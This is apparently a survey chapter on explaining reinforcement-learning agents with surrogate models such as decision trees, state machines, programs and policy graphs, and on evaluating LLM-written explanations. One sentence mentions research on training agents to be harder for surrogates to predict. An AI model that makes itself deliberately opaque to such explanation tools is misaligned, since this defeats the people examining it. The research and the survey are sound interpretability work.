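Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that, like the original network, played perfectly in testing. A proof program then found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't fail in that case. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree, and then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

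The flaw was the tree's own, despite its perfect score, and the proof likewise holds only for the tree and not for the network.

Later papers built on these 2018 results. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended the method to tasks with several agents. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAgger's, still do not give the best trade-off between size and performance.

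### Local trees of future actions

The local trees of Mern and colleagues show what the agent may do from one starting state, so their nodes are actions instead of tests. The algorithm builds such a tree in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the starting state. The original agent's action there becomes the root.
2. Simulate this action once for each copy. If the environment is partly random, the copies end up in different states.
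3. Look up the original agent's action in each new state and group the copies by action. Each group becomes a branch.
4. Continue in the same way from each branch until the episode ends, the tree reaches its maximum depth, or too few copies are left in the branch.

To keep the tree narrow, the algorithm first tries a single branch in which all the copies take the most common action. It adds branches until the estimated loss from making copies share an action is small enough, or until the tree reaches a maximum width. Each node shows the agent's probability of reaching it, the return the agent can expect, and examples of states that lead there.

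Mern and colleagues measured the loss from this simplification in their grid world with traps. In the standard setting, the agent had four actions, and each move succeeded 90% of the time and was random otherwise. Each tree used 1,000 copies, and a branch needed at least 250 of them to grow further, so the tree covered only fairly common courses of action. The table shows averages over 2,500 trees per setting.

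| Setting | Change in performance | Average depth of the leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −4.4% | 4.2 |
| Moves always succeed | 0.0% | 4.0 |
| Moves succeed 70% of the time | −8.0% | 4.4 |
| 8 actions | −2.6% | 2.6 |
| 16 actions | −1.0% | 1.5 |
| Maximum depth of 3 | −1.3% | 2.0 |

If moves always succeed, there is only one possible future, and the tree represents it exactly. Randomness causes a loss, but the figure for 70% has a standard error of 4 points, so it isn't clearly worse than the standard setting. The losses in the last three rows are probably smaller because the original agent, which took over at the end of each branch, did so sooner in these settings, not because the trees were better. The original agent was also an exact solution of the grid world, not a neural network.

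A second test did use a neural network, which chose the order in which five cities would start vaccinating during an epidemic. The trees lost 1.6% of the score, while a linear model fitted around a single state with LIME, a popular explanation method, lost 23.0%. However, the comparison favours the trees, because the network still picks among the actions that the tree allows, while the linear model presumably had to choose by itself. Most usefully, the tree showed that the network started with the cities that had more people left to protect, rather than the most heavily infected ones.

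The method can handle agents that don't see the full state, because it can track a probability for each possible state. In a computer security task, for example, the defender never knows for certain which machines an attacker controls. The tree showed that the defender kept scanning one part of the network and cleaned a workstation only after a scan had found malware there.

A local tree covers only futures that the original agent's own choices lead to, so it can't show what would have happened after a different action. Building the tree also requires a simulator and the original agent's action values or probabilities.

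### State machines from networks with memory

Trees and policy graphs normally choose an action from a description of the current situation. Some agents use recurrent networks, which also have a memory called the hidden state. It is a list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next and updates after each observation.

Suppose an agent sees a red or green light as it enters a corridor. At the junction at the far end, it has to turn left if the light was red and right if it was green. The junction looks the same either way, so a policy graph that describes only the current view gives each turn a probability of 50%. A finite-state machine solves the problem with a few memory states:

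| Memory state | Action | After a red light | After a green light | After bare corridor | After the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | none yet | B | C | – | – |
| B | forward | – | – | B | D |
| C | forward | – | – | C | E |
| D | turn left | – | – | – | – |
| E | turn right | – | – | – | – |

Each observation moves the machine to its next memory state, which determines the action. This is a *Moore machine*. States B and C have the same action, but the machine must treat them as separate states because they lead to different turns.

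Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found a way to extract such machines. They run the agent and record its observations and hidden states. Then they train one small network on the observations and another on the hidden states, each to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct it. Each number in the code can take only a few values, such as −1, 0 and 1. With those three values, eight numbers give 3⁸ = 6,561 possible codes, though an agent may use only a few of them.

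Next, they insert the two small networks into the original one, so that its observations and memory have to pass through the codes. The agent's memory then has a finite number of states, and one can run the agent and record which state follows which. Koul and colleagues report that performance right after this change is often very close to the original network's. If it drops, more training can help. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes how to train the changed network to imitate the original.

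Of the surrogates covered here, this one stays closest to the original agent's mechanism, because it is a modified copy of the agent's network. It is also the most demanding, because it requires recording and altering the inside of the network, which an outside examiner usually can't do.

The machine is also harder to read than its size suggests, because the extraction labels states with codes rather than names like "has seen a red light". In the corridor example, a reader can work out what state B means from the observation that leads to it. This is much harder with dozens of states and coded observations, and some states may not match any idea a person has.

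Saulières lists these machines among the graphs, together with policy graphs, but an edge in a state machine shows how the agent's memory changes after an observation, not where an action leads. The machine doesn't estimate which observation will come next, so it doesn't contain a world model.

### Programs

A program can combine tests, arithmetic and memory in a few lines. Finding a good one is hard because the number of possible programs is enormous and a small change to a program can ruin it.

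Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, worked on this problem with the racing simulator TORCS. Their method starts from a *sketch*, a human-written template that restricts which programs the search may consider. The sketch for TORCS allowed if–then tests that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering tool. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up three terms, based on the current gap, the sum of recent gaps, and how fast the reading is changing.

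The search uses a trained network as a guide:

1. Record the network driving a lap.
2. Find several programs that imitate it well, let each of them drive, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Let the current program drive a lap, and look up what the network would have done at each point. Add these examples to the data, as in DAgger.
4. Try programs with a similar structure, adjust their numbers, and move to the one whose actions are closest to the network's.
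5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. Of the car's 29 sensors, it uses only two, for engine speed and position on the track. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the target engine speed is 0.44, and otherwise it is 0.40. The program then calculates

acceleration = 3.97 × (current gap) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed)

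An engineer can see at once that the last term holds the car back when the engine is speeding up, but someone unfamiliar with PID controllers will get much less out of the formula.

The table compares the network with several programs on an easier and a harder track. The reward is an average per time step.

| Driver | Lap time, easier | Reward, easier | Lap time, harder | Reward, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
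| Original network | 0:54.27 | 118.39 | 1:49.66 | 71.23 |
| Program | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |
| Program without if–then tests | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | none | none |

The program lost 2.6% of the reward on the easier track and 22.9% on the harder one. The difference in lap times was larger, with the program 13% slower on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. The if–then tests, which are the easiest part to read, made almost no difference on the easier track. Without the sketch, or without the extra examples from step 3, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish the race.

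The program was also better than the network in some ways. It steered more smoothly and completed races on four tracks it had never seen, while the network crashed on all of them. When the two sensors the program relies on failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres. But a program that finishes on a new track can't explain why the network crashes there. Verma and colleagues say that they use the network only to guide the search for a high reward, and don't aim to match it perfectly.

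The programs can store recent sensor readings, but they contain no world model. They also need inputs that already have a meaning, such as engine speed, and someone who knows the task well enough to write the sketch. More recent work depends less on a detailed sketch. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns oblique trees into short programs that people can edit, and reports that the programs perform as well as the original agents.

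### Several models fitted to the same agents

The results so far come from different tasks and different original agents, so they can't show which kind of model loses the least. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, made a direct comparison. They took trained networks for 16 tasks and fitted about 40,000 surrogates to them, of four kinds:

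- linear models
- ordinary trees, in five sizes from 4 to 128 nodes
- oblique trees, in the same five sizes
- very small neural networks, in four sizes from 2×2 to 16×16

They measured each surrogate's return over 100 episodes, on a scale from a random agent's return to the original network's. They also compared behaviour cloning with DAgger and with a version of DAgger that uses VIPER's weights. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger, which supports Ross and colleagues' argument that recordings of the original agent are not enough.

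How much the surrogates lost depended strongly on the task:

| Tasks | Average result | Kind of model that tended to do best |
|---|---|---|
| 8 simple control tasks, such as CartPole | almost always matched the original | small neural networks |
| 4 simulated robots | did not match the original well | not clear |
| 4 Atari games, with objects as features | did not match the original well | trees |

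Despite the low averages, fairly simple surrogates solved Pong, which has 20 features, and half-cheetah, which has 17. No surrogate of any kind or size solved Seaquest, which has 180 features. The standard for "solved" was fairly lenient, since the researchers lowered some of the usual thresholds, and in Pong it meant a score of 14 out of 21. The Pong result fits the earlier results from VIPER, in which a tree of 127 nodes scored 20. The evidence on Atari is also thinner, with about 400 surrogates compared with 35,000 for the simple tasks.

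Kohler and colleagues plot return against simplicity and find that the relationship varies by task. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land softly, simpler surrogates did as well as more complex ones up to a point, and a small neural network gave the best trade-off. In Pong, a tree gave the best trade-off, and only reasonably simple surrogates solved the game. The researchers suggest that limiting a model's size can stop it from fitting chance patterns in the data. A larger surrogate therefore won't necessarily lose less return.

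They measured a surrogate's simplicity by the time it takes to compute one action and by its size in bytes. To make these measurements comparable, they first rewrote every surrogate as plain Python code that does one operation after another. Trees were faster than neural networks, because a tree uses only one of its paths for each decision, but a small network could be smaller than a tree. Like a count of nodes, neither measure reflects whether the features mean anything to a reader.

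The study measured return, not fidelity, and included no policy graphs or state machines. No kind of model was best everywhere, and the same was true when the CausalXRL study measured agreement with the original agent. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Actions to Words*, writing that rules and trees often collapse in environments with many features or hidden information. They don't test this background claim, but the Seaquest results are consistent with it.

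The losses in the last column come from different tasks and can't be ranked, so the choice of model depends less on them than on what one can get from the original agent and what one wants to know. If only a log is available, the realistic options are a policy graph and a tree fitted by behaviour cloning, and only the graph shows what each action leads to. If the agent relies on memory and its network can be inspected, a state machine is the natural choice.

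| Model | Access to the original agent | Memory | World model | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy graph | a log is enough | only if a predicate records it | yes | about 0.5 points of success rate in Cartpole; in Overcooked, anything from a gain to failure |
| Decision tree (VIPER) | its action in any state, and action values | only if a feature records it | no | none in Pong with 769 nodes; 4% in half-cheetah with 9,757 |
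| Local tree | its action values or probabilities, and a simulator | yes, by tracking possible states | only for the agent's likely futures from one state | 4.4% in the standard grid world; 1.6% in vaccine planning |
| State machine | the inside of its network | yes | no | often very small |
| Program | its action in any situation | yes, recent readings | no | 2.6% on an easier race track; 22.9% on a harder one |

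## Whether a matching surrogate explains the agent

Even if a surrogate agrees with the original agent in nearly all new episodes, earns the same return and visits the same states, one can doubt that it explains the agent. This is because a surrogate that good may make the original unnecessary, and because two systems can act alike for different reasons.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should stop fitting explanations to opaque models in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, and should design readable models in the first place. Applied to agents, her case rests on a dilemma:

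1. A surrogate either takes the same action as the original agent in every situation or it doesn't.
2. If it does, it can do the original's job. One should then use the surrogate and drop the original, which leaves nothing to explain.
3. If it doesn't, it takes a different action in some situations. An explanation drawn from it there accounts for something the agent didn't do, so it is false.
4. Someone who reads a single explanation usually can't tell whether it is one of the false ones.
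5. So where mistakes are costly, one should use a transparent agent from the start.

The restriction to serious mistakes matters. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed around low-stakes decisions such as online advertising and handwriting recognition, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one false positive could be too many. For high-stakes decisions, the paper advises always aiming for a readable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, which it says most people don't even try to do.

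Step 2 is sound for anyone who can choose which agent to run. But step 5 doesn't follow from it, because training an opaque agent may be the best way to get a good transparent one. Verma and colleagues' racing programs were far worse when no trained network guided the search. Someone who trains a network, extracts a program from it and discards the network ends up with what Rudin recommends. Her advice also assumes that a good enough transparent agent exists, but none of Kohler and colleagues' surrogates could solve the Atari game Seaquest.

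The opposing argument is weakest at step 4. A surrogate with known error rates can be useful, as an imperfect medical test can, if the rates apply to the situations being explained. Suppose a surrogate driver agrees with the original on 97% of 10,000 test steps. If 100 of the test steps were near a pedestrian and the surrogate disagreed on 60 of them, its explanations near pedestrians are wrong more often than not. Even if it had agreed on all 100, so small a sample would show only that its true disagreement rate near pedestrians is probably below about 3%, assuming the steps are independent.

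A further safeguard, available only for past actions, is to compare the surrogate's action with the agent's logged action and withhold the surrogate's explanation where the two differ.

Which answer to the dilemma is available depends on the use:

| Use of the surrogate | Answer to the dilemma |
|---|---|
| Running it in place of the original | The opaque agent was a step towards a transparent one |
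| Finding faults during development | Known error rates, and the developer can check each suspected fault on the original |
| Examining somebody else's agent | Known error rates, but only for the kinds of situation tested |
| Justifying one costly decision to the person it harmed | None |

An examiner can't act on step 2, since even a perfect surrogate wouldn't let them switch off the original agent. Developers can also train agents to be harder for a surrogate to predict, as Shymanski, Nivison and Sen showed in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)* (2026).

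In the last case Rudin seems to be right. A person injured by a robot gains little from hearing that its surrogate is accurate 98% of the time, because they want to know why the robot acted as it did on that occasion. This is a good reason to have used a transparent agent, if one could have done the job.

### Same actions, different reasons

In the dilemma, an explanation is false when the surrogate's action differs from the agent's. But a surrogate can match all of the agent's actions and still give incorrect reasons for them.

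Take a delivery robot in a hospital. In its log, there was somebody in front of every closed door and nobody in front of any open one. The robot stopped at the closed doors and drove through the open ones. Two surrogates with one rule each fit this log perfectly:

| Door | Person there | In the log | Rule A: stop if the door is closed | Rule B: stop if a person is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | yes | yes, robot stopped | stop | stop |
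| open | no | yes, robot drove on | drive | drive |
| open | yes | no | drive | stop |
| closed | no | no | stop | drive |

Both rules have a fidelity of 100% and are equally simple, but only rule B is safe for someone standing in an open doorway. Recording more of the same episodes won't distinguish them. There are two actions and two unrecorded situations, so 2² = 4 deterministic policies fit this log. With six actions and ten unrecorded situations, which could easily happen in Overcooked, about 60 million would fit.

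A policy graph initially requires no guess about the unrecorded situations, because it has no nodes for them. A guess becomes necessary once the surrogate uses actions from similar states, because each unrecorded situation differs by one predicate from both recorded ones, which have opposite actions.

Someone with access to the robot can settle the matter by putting it in front of an open door with a person in the way. This suggests fitting several surrogates that match the log equally well, looking for situations where they disagree, and testing the original agent in those situations.

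A surrogate could choose the same action as the agent in every possible situation and still do so for different reasons. One robot might have a stored rule to stop for people, while another predicts the result of each action and picks the one with the highest expected reward. If collisions carry a penalty, the two may behave identically. The difference would matter if a developer removed the collision penalty from the planning robot's reward estimates. That robot would start driving into people, while the robot with the stored rule would keep stopping until further training changed the rule.

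### What behaviour and internals can each show

A behavioural account such as a policy graph can establish what the agent did in recorded situations, how often, and what followed. Some of this information is about the environment and isn't in the agent's network. For example, if a cook has no model of its partner, nobody could determine from its parameters how often the partner blocks the service counter.

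The log can't rule out behaviour in situations it doesn't include. If 600,000 steps contain no collision, the collision rate under the same conditions is probably below 1 in 200,000, again assuming independent steps. But if the agent has learned to act differently when a tomato appears, and the log has no tomatoes, that estimate doesn't cover the behaviour.

Researchers can study the network's internals by finding the part that responds to a feature, altering that part and checking whether the action changes. If it does, that part is a cause of the action in this network. The alteration is necessary because a network may respond to a feature without using it to choose an action. For the hospital robot, such a test might show that the network responds to people rather than doors, even though the two always appeared together in the log. This method requires access to the network, and its results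 can be hard to put into words, as with the coded memory states that Koul and colleagues extracted. It also gives little indication of whether the agent will succeed, because success also depends on the environment.

Sieusahai and Guzdial found that altering the objects that mattered most to the surrogate usually changed the Atari agent's action too. This test gives some causal evidence about the agent's inputs without examining the network's internals, but no evidence about the steps between input and action.

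### What the intention measures confirm

Explaining an agent by its intentions claims more than that a surrogate matches its behaviour, because it attributes a purpose to the agent. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that people supply these purposes by guessing. People readily see goals in anything that moves sensibly, so someone who guesses an agent's goals after a few episodes risks self-deception. The researchers therefore check each guess against many episodes. They still prefer people's guesses to desires that an algorithm finds in the statistics, since an algorithm may pick up spurious patterns and leave the user to work out why anyone would desire them.

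The check is better at refuting a desire, as with the cook that never delivered its soup, than at confirming one. When a desire passes the check, we can predict that the cook will probably go on to take a certain action from certain states. The cook on the pot side of the divided kitchen is predictable in this way for most of an episode.

A high intention value does not establish that the cook has the purpose in question. In the graph, a desire is a set of states and an action. If a cook never brings anything but soup to the counter, "to deliver soup" and "to empty its hands at the counter" pick out the same recorded states and the same action, so they get identical intention values. A by-product of the cook's purpose can also have a high intention value. If the way to the counter always leads past the onion dispenser, the invented desire "to move right in front of the dispenser" would have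 high intention values along the whole route. Moving the dispenser would show that this desire is a by-product, because a cook that wants to deliver soup would still reach the counter.

Low values are just as ambiguous. A long stretch without any attributed intention may mean that the agent has no desire it can act on, or that nobody listed the right one. If a high value falls without the agent fulfilling the desire, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest several possible causes, which the numbers alone don't distinguish: a conflicting intention took priority, the agent acted irrationally, it has a hidden desire, or the discretiser merged different situations.

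The terms also suggest more than the method calculates. The "commitment threshold" is the probability at which the *reader* is willing to believe in an intention, not a measure of the agent's commitment. The graph doesn't estimate the agent's beliefs, although Montese describes the intention value as reflecting the agent's motivation and its belief that it can succeed. The graph's world model records what happened, which may not be what the agent expected.

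Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues answer that people attribute intentions all the time and that doing so is useful even if it isn't formally right. This seems fair for predicting what a cook will do in a familiar kitchen. The defence is weaker when somebody wants to know what the cook will do after the kitchen changes, because the rival purposes we might attribute to the cook then lead to different actions.

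### Explanations in words, guided by a surrogate

A long list of predicates is tiresome to read, so researchers have tried having a language model turn a surrogate's reasoning into ordinary sentences. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, built such a system and evaluated it further in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). It works in three steps:

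1. Fit a decision tree to the agent.
2. For the action in question, take the tests on the path from the top of the tree to the leaf.
3. Give the language model this path, together with a description of the task and a few examples, and have it write an explanation.

The researchers present the system as needing only recorded states and actions, but they fit the tree with DAgger, which also needs access to the original agent.

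The test task was a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the real reason for each action, which is rare in this field. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, "search" agents explore every room first, and "fixed" agents ignore everything and walk a set route. In some situations, a rescue agent and a search agent would take the same action now but different ones at the next step. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanation named the right strategy, depending on what the researchers gave it.

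| Agent | Path from the tree | Samples of the agent's behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous situations | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous situations | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 nearly always described a rescue agent, presumably because one would expect rescuing in such a game. The tree corrected this because it was fitted to what the agent actually did. This is the best evidence here that a surrogate can convey an agent's reasons as well as its actions. However, each figure for the ambiguous situations comes from only 20 explanations, and hand-written strategies are probably much easier for a tree to capture than a neural network's.

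The explanations were less reliable about details than about strategies. When a search agent was heading for a distant room, they gave its strategy correctly 90% of the time but its specific goal only 25% of the time. A path contains the tests behind one action, which may not be enough to work out where the agent is going.

The fixed agents also show that a model can predict behaviour without being able to explain it. Given samples of behaviour, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly 65% of the time but never gave the right reason. It identified that the agent moved north and south and couldn't go further north from the top row. With the tree's path, it named the strategy far more often but predicted the next move correctly only 40% of the time.

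The language model also adds a source of error that the tree doesn't have, because it can *hallucinate*, or state false information as fact. In the 2023 study, half of the explanations written from behaviour samples contained hallucinations. Explanations written from tree paths contained far fewer, but still some. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so today's rates may well be different.

### Liking an explanation and predicting the agent

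People can find an explanation helpful without learning anything true from it. Hayes and Shah's comparison of robots' descriptions with experts' sentences can't detect this, because it doesn't test whether reading a robot's description helps a co-worker anticipate what the robot will do.

The 2023 study by Zhang, Guo and colleagues measured only people's opinions. Forty participants saw an action, the situation before and after it, and two explanations, and chose the more helpful explanation. Across 1,106 answers, they preferred explanations generated from tree paths to those generated from behaviour samples and to the bare path written out by a template. They didn't prefer an expert's explanations to the ones from tree paths. Hallucinations did not significantly affect their choices.

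In a smaller study, ten people had five minutes to ask the language model follow-up questions. They found this helpful when the agent was exploring, but not when it was rescuing. Like GPT-4, they had often assumed that the agent would rescue.

The 2025 study also had its 29 participants watch an agent, predict its next move, read an explanation and predict again. Separately, they compared pairs of explanations.

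| Tree-path explanation compared with | Predicting the next move | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | better | not asked |
| Explanation from behaviour samples | better | no significant difference |
| Path written out by a template | better | tree-path explanation |
| Explanation by an expert | no significant difference | expert's explanation |

Participants made much better predictions with tree-path explanations than with explanations from behaviour samples, but liked the two kinds about equally. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation as much or more even though it didn't fit this agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. This is a concern for anyone who evaluates explanations by asking people which ones they find helpful.

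The size of the improvement is less certain. Zhang, Guo and colleagues report odds ratios of about 14, 18 and 4 for the three gains in prediction, but the main text and the appendix differ on which ratio belongs to which comparison. If people were right half the time to begin with, an odds ratio of 4 would raise that to 80%, and one of 14 to 93%.

The finding that tree-path explanations were as good as an expert's is also weaker than it sounds. Predictions differed between the two in only 16 pairs. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and the difference would have been significant only if the split had been 13 to 3 or wider.

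Similarly, the researchers conclude that people can't detect hallucinations. They estimated an odds ratio of 1.62 between real and perceived hallucinations, but its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10, so people could still be quite good at detecting them. The researchers' recommendation to prevent hallucinations at the source is sensible either way.

The clearest gain in understanding comes from a study that did not use a surrogate. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) used an agent that learns its own world model, and added a second model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, that predicts what came before. Given the action a user wanted and its result, the reverse model generates the situation in which the agent would have taken that action. This resembles how the policy graph is used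 to answer "why not?" questions.

Seventy people watched a video of an agent failing to make coffee in a simulated world with unusual features such as lava. They had to work out how the world had been altered, choosing from among 16 combinations of object and event. Everyone also got four snapshots, and the 37 people in the explanation group got pictures of what the agent had expected.

| Change to the world | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
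|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

Singh and colleagues measured participants' opinions separately. The explanation group was more satisfied, reported more trust, found the task less demanding and took no longer to do it. The gain in trust is hard to interpret because the agent failed in every scenario, so the added trust may not have been warranted.

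Two features of the design made the task easier than ordinary use. The researchers deliberately trained the agents to cope with one fixed layout, so a picture of the world an agent expected nearly showed the answer. Participants also diagnosed failures after they happened instead of predicting what the agent would do. Singh and colleagues argue that an explainer outside the agent would struggle to reproduce these expectations. If they are right, a fitted surrogate may not achieve the same gain, but nobody has compared the two.

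Explanations taken straight from the agent don't always help, either. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play Overcooked with an agent whose upper level picks a readable subtask at each step, so its messages, such as "I want to put onion in pot", described its actual choices. In pilot tests, a constant stream of messages overwhelmed players, so the researchers limited the messages to moments that mattered for coordination, at least six seconds apart.

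Players without messages averaged 125 points, and players with them averaged 114. The groups didn't differ significantly in score, workload or ratings of the agent. The study was too small to detect moderate effects, but its results make a large benefit unlikely for these experienced gamers. Players who heard the messages improved fastest from session to session, but this could also be chance. One problem was that the agent sometimes changed subtask halfway, so a message that had been true no longer matched what the player saw.

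### Agents built on language models

In all these studies, someone could list the features of a situation in advance, but an agent built on a language model may have to handle a long conversation, several documents and the output of other programs. Montese asks how language-model components affect the reliability of explanations, and whether reliable explanations are always possible. She worries that language models learn to predict the next piece of text rather than to grasp meaning, and that this weakens the causal link between input and output that an explanation by purpose relies on.

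That worry applies more to the agent's inner reasons than to its behaviour. A policy graph doesn't depend on how the agent learned, and it would also be useful for a language-model agent if the agent's actions followed regular patterns in readable terms. Finding those terms is the harder problem. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect any discretiser to lose essential information even in chess, where positions are far easier to describe than conversations.

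A description that uses only a few predicates may still answer a narrow question. For a programming agent, three yes-or-no predicates might be enough to start with: whether the tests pass, whether the code has changed since the last test, and whether the user has approved the work. With the resulting eight states and actions such as "edit", "run tests", "ask" and "submit", the graph could show how often the agent submits code that fails its tests. Ordinary software can check the first two predicates.

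But the graph would miss a lot. If the user wrote twenty messages earlier that one failing test doesn't matter, submitting is reasonable, but the eight states don't include that message. Someone would have to think of this case in advance to add a predicate for it. The earlier text also acts as the agent's memory, so leaving it out would cause a lot of aliasing.

Other predicates, such as "the user's instructions conflict", require judgement. People or another language model could label the log, but any labelling errors would affect the graph. Suppose instructions conflict at 1% of steps, and the labelling model correctly labels 95% of these but also wrongly marks 5% of the rest. Only about 16% of the steps at the "conflict" node would involve a conflict, so the node would mostly describe what the agent does when instructions don't conflict.

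One can also ask a language-model agent why it did something. The answer is another output of the opaque system, and it may be merely plausible, like the accounts GPT-4 gave of the search agents when it had no tree to work from. It therefore needs to be checked against a record of what the agent does in similar situations, which again requires deciding which situations count as similar.
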